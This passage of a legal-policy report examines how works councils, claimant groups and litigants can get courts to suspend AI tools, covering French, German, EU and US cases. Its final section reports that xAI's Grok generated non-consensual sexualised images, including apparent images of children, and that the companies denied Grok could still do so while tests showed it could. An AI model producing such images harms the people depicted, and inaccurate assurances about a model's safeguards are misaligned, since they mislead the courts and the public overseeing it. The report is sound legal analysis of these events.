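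4. The council examines the project, often with an outside expert. This can delay a tool by a month, or by two if there is an expert, according to Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*. If the council says nothing by the deadline, the law treats its opinion as negative.
5. The employer must explain how it has responded to the opinion, but it doesn't have to follow it. It can then switch the tool back on.

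Unlike the invented city's Claimants' Association, a works council already has the evidence it needs. It has to show that the tool is new, that the tool is likely to affect staff and that the employer did not consult the council, which it knows first-hand.

### Five rulings on AI tools

The insurer MetLife Europe lost the first of these cases in Nanterre on 14 February 2025. The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company* (2025), an anonymous online copy of part of the order, names the company and five of its tools, including Finovox, which detects forged documents, and Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters. The company had told its council about the project in January 2024 but maintained that it did not have to consult. The council sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September.

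MetLife argued that its use of the tools was only a pilot, but the judge called it a first implementation, according to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*. All the employees concerned were already using the tools, at least in part. Thirteen months after the company had first mentioned the project, the judge suspended the tools until the consultation closed.

On 15 July 2025 a court in the Paris suburb of Créteil ruled against Infopro Digital, which publishes trade magazines such as *L'Usine nouvelle*. The company's AI tools transcribed recordings, polished and summarised texts, and drafted articles. According to a statement by the staff representatives, SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative à Gisi*, the company had argued that generative AI was not a new technology and would not affect jobs or the organisation of work. The judge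 thought it beyond serious dispute that AI was new and was likely to affect working conditions in the press.

This was the first French ruling to expressly treat an AI tool as a new technology under the consultation rule, as CMS's *L'IA suspendue* notes. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation closed, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day of breach, but let the company's internal working groups on AI continue.

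The public broadcaster France Télévisions won half of its case in Paris on 2 September 2025. Its chatbot Raiponse, which answers employees' questions about matters such as leave, had existed since 2022, and the works council had given an opinion on the first version. The second version ran on a large language model. The judge found that it only covered more topics and gave better answers, and refused to suspend it. The council worried that wrong answers might lead employees to give up their rights, but this risk was not new, since the old version had been right only about 85% of the time.

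The other tool, MedIAGen, gave staff secure access to commercial AI models and let them build their own assistants. About 800 people had used it since 2024, and the company planned to offer it to everyone. France Télévisions argued that it only made existing services safer and that nobody had to use it. In its *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris suspended MedIAGen's deployment until the consultation had taken place, on penalty of €1,500 a day for up to six months. It is not entirely clear from the order whether the 800 existing users also had to stop.

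At CS Group, a software company with 2,241 employees, the tools, Napta and Cornerstone Skills, recorded employees' skills and helped match people to projects. They were to replace an older product called Whoz. The judge in Nanterre accepted the company's point that Whoz already used AI, and also that the new functions did not go substantially beyond the old ones. But only two business units had used Whoz, while all employees would use the new tools, and managers would draw on the data in annual reviews.

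The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) ordered a consultation with workers' representatives and suspended two AI products until it had taken place. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* concludes that a tool's effects on staff now matter more than the novelty of its technology. An employer therefore can't avoid consultation by showing that it used something similar before.

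A works council lost a case in Paris on 10 February 2026 after voting to appoint an expert to examine Microsoft's assistant Copilot 365, which the employer was offering to volunteers for four months. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*, the judge held that consultation was premature during a short trial, and that the tool had very limited effects on working conditions because it was not tied to particular tasks or jobs. The judge also found the council's fears about heavier workloads and job losses too speculative.

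The MetLife and Copilot rulings can be reconciled. An employer doesn't have to consult on a trial that helps it decide whether to adopt a tool, but it does have to consult on a trial that carries out a decision already made. Companies can use this distinction to avoid consultation by calling the early months of a rollout a voluntary trial. CMS accepts that a council could demand a consultation if a trial went on so long that the outcome was no longer open.

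The council also chose a weak argument. It relied on the rule about important changes to health, safety or working conditions, not on the separate rule about new technology that had succeeded in the earlier cases. CMS doubts that the council would have won under the technology rule either, since the judge found no precise effect on anybody's work.

### How much did the stops achieve?

Infopro is the best-documented example of what happens after an order. According to the staff representatives, in SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), the company waited until late August to act and then blocked only ChatGPT and an assistant called Digi, although the representatives thought the order covered every generative AI tool. The consultation began in late September. The councils' experts criticised the lack of training and information,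 and both councils gave unfavourable opinions. By 9 December the company had announced that it was reopening the two tools.

The tools were off for just over three months. Management promised a training plan but refused an AI charter and regular consultations as the project developed. This account comes from one side of a bitter dispute, but it is consistent with the law, which allowed Infopro to proceed after hearing the objections.

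In May 2026 Infopro announced that it would cut all 19 of its permanent sub-editor posts and create five posts for editors working with AI across 26 titles (SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital : comment licencier économiquement avec 27% de marge ?* (2026)). Workers' representatives complained that managers could not show them any magazine that AI had checked without human help.

In September the court in Créteil suspended the plan at Gisi, the Infopro subsidiary where eight of the posts were. This time the works council relied on risks to employees' health and safety. It argued that the company had never simulated the new way of working or measured the extra work of checking the AI's output. The judge ordered real tests, including complete trial issues of magazines, to find out which of the sub-editors' tasks the tool could do. Infopro would owe €8,000 for each day it disobeyed over three months,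 according to Paquette (2026), in *LSA, l'Usine Nouvelle… la justice retoque le remplacement des journalistes par l'IA*.

The second order was more useful to the employees than the first. A consultation ends even if the council still objects to the tool, but the September suspension ends only once the company has produced evidence about how well its plan works. That evidence could still support Infopro's plan, and the company could then cut the posts. The council also needed an expert's report to win, so this kind of suspension is harder to get than one for a missed consultation.

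On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal confirmed the broad reading of the consultation rule. It held that a technology counts as new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere or employees have already used AI on their own initiative. Flichy Grangé does not name the employer, a specialist media company with rules on ChatGPT and its own editorial assistant. This was probably the Infopro dispute, because the facts are very similar and appeals from Créteil go to this court. If so, the ruling came more than five months after the tools had been switched back on.

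Some employers have not accepted the duty to consult workers' representatives. On 30 September 2026, a managers' union at RATP, which runs the Paris metro, filed a formal alert accusing the company of introducing AI without this consultation. The alert obliges management to meet the union within five working days but does not stop any tool (ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026)).

Even urgent court proceedings can take months. The France Télévisions council sued in May 2025 and got its ruling almost four months later. CS Group's council waited about ten weeks, although the company voluntarily paused the rollout once the case had begun. Penalties also vary considerably. CS Group risked €500 a day for at most 90 days on each of two orders, or €45,000 per order, which a company of its size could treat as an ordinary business expense.

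The main criticism from the employers' side is that judges suspend tools on mere suspicion. In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, the law professor Grégoire Loiseau objects that the Paris judge admitted MedIAGen's effects were not yet precisely known. He thinks a council should have to identify a foreseeable risk before a judge suspends a tool, particularly when hundreds of people have used it for months. He adds that a late consultation makes sense only if the company can still change its plans, because a suspension always has drawbacks.

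His second point is sound, and the Paris judge addressed it by noting that the final decision could still benefit from the council's opinion. His first is harder to accept. A council normally learns about a tool's effects through the consultation, so if it had to prove them beforehand, the employers who disclosed the least would be the hardest to stop. But with 800 people using MedIAGen, the council could at least have asked some of them about its effects.

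### Germany requires agreement

Under section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any equipment capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Most workplace software records who did what and when, so the rule covers many AI tools that employers did not buy for surveillance.

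If the employer goes ahead without agreement, the council can ask a labour court for an injunction. Neither side can get its way by waiting for a deadline to pass, as a French employer can. If they cannot agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision replaces the agreement. The board can allow the tool on conditions, such as a ban on managers using its logs to justify a dismissal, so the council has a strong bargaining position but not a permanent veto.

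A works council has to show that monitoring is possible, and in January 2024 a group works council failed to do so at the Hamburg labour court. The employer had published guidelines for ChatGPT and allowed staff to use it, which they did in a web browser with private accounts. The council asked the court for an urgent order to stop this, arguing that OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, collected data about the users.

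The court refused because the employer could not see that data, so knowing that OpenAI held a record would not put employees under pressure from their employer. The council also argued that the guidelines regulated employees' conduct, which also requires its agreement, but the court treated them as instructions about how to do the work, which an employer may give alone.

The result would probably have been different if the employer had supplied company accounts whose logs it could read. German law therefore has the odd effect that an employer does not have to involve the works council if it leaves staff to use their own accounts, even though it then has less control over confidential data than if it bought a secure service. The Paris Court of Appeal reached the opposite result for a company that, like the German employer, had a policy on ChatGPT, but had also built its own assistant.

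German councils have also been able to get advice more easily since 2021, because the law assumes that they need an expert when they have to assess AI, and the employer pays. In France, the employer normally pays 80% of the cost of an expert on new technology and the council pays the rest.

### Representatives who can stop work themselves

A works council must persuade a judge to stop an AI tool, but in Sweden, Norway and most of Australia, an elected safety representative can order colleagues to stop dangerous work at once. An official may review the order afterwards.

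| Country | Danger required | What the representative must do first | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health | Ask the employer to remove the danger | A decision by the Work Environment Authority |
| Norway | Immediate danger to employees' life or health | Make sure that nothing else would avert it | A decision by the Labour Inspection Authority |
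| Australia (states and territories with the model safety law) | Reasonable concern about a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard | Consult the employer, unless there is no time | A settlement with the employer, if necessary with an inspector's help |

Safety representatives would hesitate to use this power if they had to pay for a mistaken stop. Swedish and Norwegian law protects them from claims for the employer's losses, and Australian law protects those who act in good faith. An Australian court or tribunal can also disqualify a representative who uses the power for an improper purpose.

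The power suits physical dangers that someone on site can recognise. If an AI-controlled forklift failed to detect people, a representative could stop work around it within minutes. A tool that sets exhausting shifts or gives unfair performance scores may also damage people's health, but the harm builds up over months, so a representative would struggle to show that it was immediate.

A case from Swedish hospitals helps show how far staff can stop software. In November 2024 the region of Västra Götaland, in western Sweden, introduced Millennium, a patient-record system from the American company Oracle, at hospitals and clinics around the city of Borås. Millennium is not primarily an AI system, but clinical staff depended on it for almost everything they did. They quickly reported that it was putting patients at risk, and within days the region paused it and went back to its older systems.

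Doctors and other staff had been warning about Millennium before the launch, and their complaints clearly mattered. But the region's management decided to pause it, so the episode is not evidence that the statutory stop works on software. The statute would have been an awkward fit anyway, because it protects the life and health of employees and the most serious danger was to patients. A representative could have argued that the system put staff under dangerous strain, but that is much harder to establish in the first days of a launch.

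### What claimants could borrow

The invented city's caseworkers would use the fraud system's flags in their work. Under rules like the French ones, their representatives could insist on a consultation before the system went live, and a court could suspend the system if the city refused. This would help claimants only if the caseworkers' concerns happened to match theirs. The caseworkers might object to the extra checking but have no view on frozen payments, or they might welcome software that found fraud for them. A safety representative could do even less, since a frozen payment doesn't endanger the caseworker.

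Claimants would be better off with a similar right. The city council could pass a rule that no system may freeze benefits until the Claimants' Association has had two months to examine it with an independent expert. If the city skipped this step, the Association could ask a judge to suspend the freezes even if it didn't know the system's error rate. Without the rule, by the claimants' figure, the system would wrongly freeze 120 people's payments in those two months.

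But after the two months, the city could start the freezes over the Association's objections, just as Infopro reopened its tools. The German model would prevent this by requiring the city and the Association to agree on the conditions of use. If they couldn't agree, a board with a neutral chair would set the conditions. The board could impose the monthly audit rule, which the claimants would struggle to get into the city's contract with the vendor.

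A board of this kind can also weigh the city's interest in catching fraud better than a court can, because it can adjust the conditions and not just allow or forbid the system. But the Association would be a weaker negotiator than a works council, which has elected members, paid time for its work and colleagues who see the tool every day. Benefit claimants come and go, seldom know one another and may want to keep their claims private. Besides funding the Association, the rule would have to set out how claimants choose their representatives.

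## Who may ask a court to stop an AI system?

The French works councils could stop AI tools because the law let them sue and nobody doubted that the tools concerned them. A welfare claimant might fail on either point. To ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, she normally needs a right to sue over the breach, which lawyers call a private right of action when a statute gives it to private persons. She also needs standing, which means that the court may hear her on the matter. American federal courts test the two separately, and a person can have one without the other.

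### Rules that only officials can enforce

Title VI of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids race discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, which includes many city benefits offices. Regulations under the Act also covered practices that harm one race more than others, even if nobody intended that. Scoring software is more likely to discriminate in this way, since few cities would instruct it to treat one race worse.

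In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of offering the driving-licence test only in English. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that private people may sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. The majority assumed that regulations covering more than intentional discrimination were valid, but left federal officials to enforce them. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own version of those regulations.

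Colorado's 2024 AI law also left enforcement to officials, giving the state's attorney general sole authority and ruling out a private right of action. The law required companies to take steps against discrimination by AI tools that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. A rejected tenant who thought the landlord's software was biased could not have used the law to ask a judge to make the landlord stop using it.

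Colorado's AI bias law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. In April Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. On 27 April a federal court approved a pause in enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI could therefore go to court before the law took effect, while the people the law was meant to protect could not have sued even after a breach.

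State lawmakers were already planning to replace the 2024 law. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes a draft, backed by the governor, that would drop compulsory bias audits and rely mainly on telling people that AI is in use. One of the 2024 law's sponsors expected the replacement to settle whether the vendor or the deployer is liable under Colorado's existing civil-rights law. That would help someone who has a discrimination claim and doesn't know whom to sue, but it would not let her sue a company for breaching the AI law's own duties. Unless the replacement adds that right, only the state can enforce those duties.

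### Illinois and Clearview AI

Illinois took the opposite approach in its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company must tell people in writing and get their written consent before it collects their fingerprints or face scans. "Any person aggrieved" by a breach may sue for an injunction and $1,000, or $5,000 if the breach was intentional or reckless. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a case about an amusement park that took a 14-year-old's thumbprint, the state's Supreme Court held that a person may sue over a breach of the Act without showing any further harm.

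Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites, turned the faces into numerical "faceprints" and sold a search service to police forces and companies. The people in the photographs had no contract with Clearview, and most had never heard of it. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union and several Illinois groups, including one that supports survivors of sexual violence, sued in a state court. They asked for an injunction, not damages.

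The parties settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed to a permanent, nationwide ban on giving most private companies access to its faceprint database, and agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Illinois residents can ask Clearview to block their faces from search results, but they have to send it a photograph to do so. Clearview admitted no wrongdoing and kept its most important customers, which were federal agencies and police forces in other states.

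The nationwide ban is unusual for a lawsuit under one state's law, and it was possible because Clearview agreed to it. A judge might not have ordered as much. The part of the settlement that covers Illinois police expires in 2027.

A separate class action against Clearview ended in March 2025, when a federal judge approved a settlement. It gives people a claim to 23% of the company's value if Clearview collected images of their faces without their consent, so they will get more money if the company grows. A group of state attorneys general objected that the settlement would not stop Clearview's practices.

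The Act would not help the welfare claimants. It exempts government bodies, and also contractors while they are working for a state or local government.

### Standing in the American federal courts

Under the US Constitution, federal courts may decide only real disputes, so a claimant must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. In the leading modern case, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company used software to compare people's names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. The software compared only first and last names, so it produced many false matches. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after seeing a false match for him.

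Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses. The remaining 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no business had seen it during the period the case covered. By five votes to four, the justices held that only the first group had standing over the false alerts. The majority compared an unsent alert to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. The dissenters thought a person is obviously worse off when a company's files label her a possible terrorist and the company is ready to give that label to businesses that ask.

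Many people affected by AI have been scored by a system but cannot show that anyone acted on the score. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that 6,332 people in a similar position could not sue for damages over misleading alerts in their credit files, because the company had not sent those files to any third party. The Court said that a risk of future harm can still support an injunction if it is imminent and substantial. But to get an injunction, someone whom a system has already harmed must show that it is likely to harm them again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked unconscious could sue for money but could not ask the court to restrict chokeholds, because he couldn't show that officers would probably choke him again.

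Standing is harder still to establish for people who object to a product that others use. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the drug regulator's decision to relax its rules on an abortion pill. They did not prescribe the pill, and the regulator did not require them to do anything. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing. It also rejected their organisations' claim to standing, which was based on money spent on research and campaigning against the regulator, because an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing".

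Someone who thinks a chatbot is dangerous in other people's hands is in much the same position as those doctors. A flagged welfare claimant is in a different position because the city uses the system on her. The ruling is a bigger obstacle for a campaign group that wants to sue in its own name after paying for an investigation into a scoring tool. The group would normally need to find a member whom the tool had harmed and sue on that member's behalf.

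These limits do not bind state courts. In another Clearview case, *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), three Illinois residents sued in state court and carefully alleged no injury beyond the breach of the Act. Clearview moved the case to federal court and then had to argue that the residents had suffered a real injury. It failed, and the case went back to state court, where the residents did not need to show such an injury.

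### How far an injunction reaches after *Trump v. CASA*

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of some babies born in the United States. Several federal judges blocked the order nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that federal judges probably have no power to do this. An injunction may go only as far as necessary to give complete relief to each plaintiff with standing. The Court's reasoning concerns the powers of federal courts in general, so it should also apply when the defendant is a city or a company.

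Complete relief for one person sometimes protects everybody. The majority gave the example of someone who plays loud music at night. If one neighbour sues, the judge can only order the music turned down, which helps the whole street. An order keeping Waymo's cars off Austin's roads at school-bus hours would work the same way, because the cars cannot be made to obey the law for only one child.

The invented city's fraud system is different because the city can exempt one person from it. If a claimant won, the city could restart her payments and keep freezing those of 200 other people every month. Complying with the order would cost the city almost nothing, so it would have little reason to fix the software. Somebody else would then have to sue, and the people least able to do so would go without payments the longest.

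The usual way around this limit is a class action, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position and the judge's order covers them all. Less than two weeks after *CASA*, a federal judge in New Hampshire protected a nationwide class of babies from the citizenship order. Women whom xAI's chatbot Grok depicted in sexual deepfakes have also brought a proposed class action. A California judge has refused to pause that case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

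A class action takes more work than seeking one of the nationwide orders that *CASA* ended, and it needs experienced lawyers. An advantage is that the judge must check that the people suing fairly represent the rest of the class, so one angry claimant could not easily stop a system that most claimants didn't mind.

### The lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines

Some American environmental laws let almost anyone enforce them through citizen suits, within limits. Under the Clean Air Act, "any person may commence a civil action on his own behalf" against a polluter, as quoted in *Group Against Smog and Pollution, Inc. v. Shenango Incorporated*.

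1. The claimant must warn the polluter, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and then wait 60 days.
2. If the government is already pursuing the same violation diligently in court, the claimant cannot bring her own case.
3. If she wins, the court can order the polluter to stop and to pay a penalty for each day of violation. The penalties go to the US Treasury.

People have brought more than 2,000 citizen suits under environmental laws in five decades, according to work by the law professor Sarah Morath that the Sabin Center summarises in *The End of Citizen Suits for Environmental Protection?*

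The NAACP, the American civil-rights organisation, warned xAI on 13 February 2026 and sued 60 days later, on 14 April. The case concerns gas turbines that xAI installed in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2, its data centre across the state line in Memphis. The NAACP does not allege that Grok, the model that runs there, harms anybody. If the NAACP wins, xAI will have to stop the turbines or get permits and pollution controls for them, but it could keep running Grok on electricity from elsewhere.

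In its complaint, the NAACP lists at least 27 turbines, which could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, and seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The nearest homes are half a mile away. xAI replied that the turbines were mobile because they sat on trailers, and that Mississippi's regulator had told it in July 2025 that they needed no permit. It also argued that the NAACP lacked standing (Mississippi Today (2026), in *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*).

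On 15 June the federal government asked to join the case to end it. This was the first time it had done so in a citizen suit against a private defendant, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*. A Pentagon declaration described the military's reliance on xAI's model and called its continued operation a matter of "paramount national security", as quoted by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In July the government told the court that the head of the EPA also supported the request, correcting an apparent mistake in the original motion (Kanu and Wittenberg 2026, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*).

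The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that the government's right to join any citizen suit under the Clean Air Act includes a right to end one. It adds that because the penalties go to the Treasury, the NAACP is enforcing the law for the public, a task that the Constitution gives to the president's officials. The government relied partly on a 2023 ruling about whistleblowers who sue companies for defrauding it, since officials may end those cases over the whistleblower's objection.

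Claimants under the Clean Air Act sue for themselves, whereas a whistleblower sues for the government under a statute that expressly lets officials dismiss the case. The Clean Air Act has no such provision. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the suit but ruled that it could not end the case alone. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that would allow it, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement by lawyers for the NAACP. The government then filed a claim against the NAACP for a declaration that it can end the suit (Moltzen (2026), *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

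On 30 October Judge Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she held that the NAACP was entitled to sue under the Act, that the turbines were not mobile and that citizen suits are constitutional. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

Even this broad right to sue has not led to a quick stop. On 6 May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before a full trial, based on a provisional view of the case. At the end of October, Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* still listed no ruling on the request.

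The government's argument matters beyond pollution because lawmakers could include citizen suits in an AI statute. xAI and conservative legal activists are challenging private groups' right to enforce several major laws, according to ABC News' *A pillar of environmental enforcement is targeted by Trump* (2026). If they succeed, officials who chose not to act against an AI company could also prevent everyone else from acting. An AI statute would be less vulnerable to this challenge if it let people ask only for an injunction, because the constitutional argument relies heavily on penalties that belong to the Treasury. But a company that risked no penalty could break the law until somebody sued.

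### Who can sue in the European Union

The EU leaves most questions of standing to its member states, but it requires them to let certain organisations sue. Under Directive 2020/1828, bodies that a member state has approved, typically consumer associations, can ask a court to stop a company from breaking any of a long list of laws, which now includes the AI Act. The body does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was careless, and it does not need permission from the consumers it protects.

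A consumer association could use the EU's Representative Actions Directive against a lender whose credit-scoring system broke the AI Act, once the Act's duties for such systems apply in December 2027. The Act's bans already apply. The directive probably would not help welfare claimants, because it covers businesses that harm consumers, and a city that checks benefit claims is not doing business with them. Member states may go further than the directive. Dutch law, for example, lets foundations sue over almost any shared interest, and a Dutch court has already ruled in a case about Grok.

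The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, covers cities as well as companies. Under Article 80, a person can authorise a non-profit organisation to sue on her behalf. Member states may also let such organisations sue without anyone's authorisation, as Germany does. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case that Germany's consumer federation brought against Meta, that the organisation need not identify any affected person. In an American federal court, by contrast, an association must normally identify an injured member.

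A person who wins in court may still not get an order stopping the conduct. In a case the EU Court of Justice decided in September 2025 (C-655/23), a man had applied for a job at a German bank, Quirin Privatbank. A bank employee sent a message about the applicant's salary expectations to the wrong person on a networking site, and that person knew him. The applicant asked the German courts to forbid the bank from making such a disclosure again.

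The EU Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not itself give people a right to an injunction against future misuse of their data if they are not asking for the data to be erased. Member states may provide that right under their own law. The court also held that annoyance or fear of a loss of reputation can justify compensation if the person proves it, and that obtaining an injunction does not reduce the compensation. Whether a claimant can get an injunction therefore depends on the country she lives in, although the right to compensation is the same throughout the EU.

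### Three people sue the invented city

Suppose a court receives separate claims from a claimant whose payments are frozen, the Claimants' Association, and a neighbour who also receives benefits but whom the system has never flagged.

| Who sues | If the city is American (federal court) | If the city is in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant with frozen payments | Has standing, but an order need cover only her | Can sue over the use of her data; a ban on future freezes depends on national law |
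| Claimants' Association | Can normally sue only through a harmed member | Can sue with claimants' authorisation, or without it where national law allows |
| Neighbour on benefits, never flagged | Probably has no standing | Can sue if the system unlawfully processes her data |

In the United States, the claimant could use a federal statute, Section 1983, which lets people sue cities for violating their constitutional rights. She could argue that the city took her income without a fair hearing. But the freeze lasts six weeks, and once the city has paid her, it can argue that there is nothing left to decide. She could reply that the same data will probably trigger another flag. A class action would be safer, because once a judge has approved the class, the case can continue after her own payments restart.

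The neighbour's risk of a wrongful freeze depends on how many people claim benefits. If the city has 40,000 claimants and the flags are spread evenly, 2,400 people, or 6%, are flagged in a year. By the claimants' figure, 720 of those flags are wrong, so an honest neighbour has roughly a 1.8% chance of a wrongful freeze within a year. A federal judge would probably not call that a substantial and imminent risk.

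She would be better placed in the EU, because the system has to process her data to decide not to flag her. If that processing is unlawful, it infringes her rights even though her payments continue. A neighbour who claims no benefits has no data in the system, so the GDPR would not help her. A neighbour in the US might do better, since many state courts let local taxpayers sue to stop their city from spending money illegally.

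An American city council could spare the Association most of these difficulties by giving it an express right to sue in state court, as some cities' surveillance ordinances already do for residents. That right should include the ability to seek an order covering every claimant. It might not work in federal court, where a city cannot waive the requirement of a concrete injury, but state courts can set their own rules on who may sue.

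## When does a court order a private company to stop?

Even if a claimant has standing and a right to sue, a judge who agrees that the company broke the law may award her money instead of ordering it to stop using the system. A full trial can also take years, so someone whose altered photograph is circulating usually needs an order before the court has heard all the evidence.

### What a judge has to weigh

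In the United States, the test for an injunction after trial comes from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). A jury had found that eBay's fixed-price sales infringed a patent held by MercExchange, a small patent-licensing company. Before this decision, federal courts had almost automatically ordered patent infringers to stop. The Supreme Court ended that practice and required claimants to meet a four-part test.

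1. She has suffered an irreparable injury, meaning one that a later remedy cannot put right.
2. Money would not adequately compensate her.
3. The hardship she would suffer without the order justifies the hardship it would cause the defendant.
4. The order would not harm the public interest.

The ruling moved patents from what Calabresi and Melamed call a property rule towards a liability rule, because an infringer can sometimes keep using the invention and pay for it.

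The test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar off California because it could injure whales. The claimant must show that she is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm before the case ends. The balance of hardships must also favour her, and the order must be in the public interest. The groups lost in the Supreme Court because the justices thought the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any injury to the whales.

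The American judge Richard Posner expressed the reasoning behind such tests as a formula in 1986. A judge should grant the order if

$$P \times H_c > (1-P) \times H_d$$

Here *P* is the chance that the claimant will win at trial, *H<sub>c</sub>* is the irreparable harm she will suffer if the judge refuses the order, and *H<sub>d</sub>* is the irreparable harm the defendant will suffer if the judge grants it.

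Suppose a judge gives the claimants in the invented city a 40% chance of winning. Letting the freezes continue until the trial would cost innocent people $100,000, and pausing them would cost the city $50,000 that it could never recover. If the claimants could never recover any of their loss either, their side of the formula would come to $40,000 and the city's to $30,000, so the judge should stop the freezes. But if the city would later repay all but $40,000 of the loss, the claimants' side would fall to $16,000 and the judge should refuse.

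Few judges do numerical calculations, but under *Winter* a 40% chance of winning would normally be too low. The federal appeals court for California and other western states is more flexible and accepts "serious questions" about who should win if the hardships tip sharply towards the claimant and she meets the other requirements.

English judges use a test from *American Cyanamid v. Ethicon* (1975) to decide whether to order a company to stop before trial. The claimant needs to show only that there is a serious question to be tried, because the House of Lords, then the highest court, did not want judges to hold a miniature trial on written evidence. If damages at trial would be enough for her, the judge normally makes no order. If not, the judge considers whether money from the claimant could compensate the defendant for a mistaken order, and she usually has to promise to pay it. If doubt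 remains, the judge looks at the "balance of convenience", or which side would suffer more from a wrong decision, and may leave things as they are. The test is stricter for orders that restrict publication before trial, since the claimant must normally show that she is likely to win.

In the Netherlands, a claimant can bring summary proceedings, known as *kort geding*, and usually doesn't need a full trial. A single judge considers whether the matter is urgent, whether the claimant would probably win full proceedings, and how the two sides' interests compare. The claimant does not have to prove separately that money would be an inadequate remedy. The order is provisional, so a court in full proceedings can reach a different conclusion.

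### Fifty days in Amsterdam

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, used summary proceedings to challenge xAI's chatbot Grok. In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced that people on his social network X could use Grok to edit pictures posted there. Users began using it to undress strangers in photographs without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

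xAI limited image generation to paying users on about 9 January and announced further restrictions later that month. Offlimits did not think they worked. On 4 February it wrote to demand that the companies stop, and it got no reply. On 19 February it went to court, which set a hearing for 12 March. The judgment followed on 26 March, 50 days after the letter.

The Amsterdam District Court (2026) first had to decide whether it could hear the case against xAI, an American company. xAI's own privacy policy named it as the company responsible for Dutch residents' personal data, so the GDPR let the court hear the claim about undressing real people. The judge also found that Offlimits could sue on behalf of the people it wanted to protect. Because the foundation was asking for a ban and no damages, it faced lighter requirements under Dutch law and did not have to name supporters or show how many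 it had. This matters here because a woman who wants people to forget a fake nude image has good reason to keep her name out of a lawsuit about it.

The companies said they too wanted to prevent such images, and their own terms of service prohibited them. The two sides disagreed only about whether the companies were already doing enough and whether a court order was necessary.

On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could still produce intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse images. The two sides met on 9 March, and the lawyers asked Offlimits for the accounts, prompts and results behind its claim that Grok could. After the meeting, Offlimits tried Grok again and obtained a sexualised video from a photograph of a real person, without Grok checking whether that person had consented. It sent its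 examples to the companies on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

The judge wrote that the test took place on the same day as the denial. The judgment's chronology dates the letter containing the denial three days earlier, but this makes little difference because the companies repeated their position in court.

**The promised safeguards.** xAI relied on the measures it had introduced in January. The judge found several problems with this defence.

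- The companies said that the images were impossible, but they also said that nobody could technically guarantee complete compliance.
- The January measures covered Grok's website and the version inside X, but apparently not the separate Grok app.
- The companies had repeated Offlimits' prompts and reported that the version inside X refused them. The judge did not think this was enough to remove the doubt.
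- They had not tested prompts that mentioned children's ages, because doing so is illegal. They therefore had little basis for saying that such prompts could never work.

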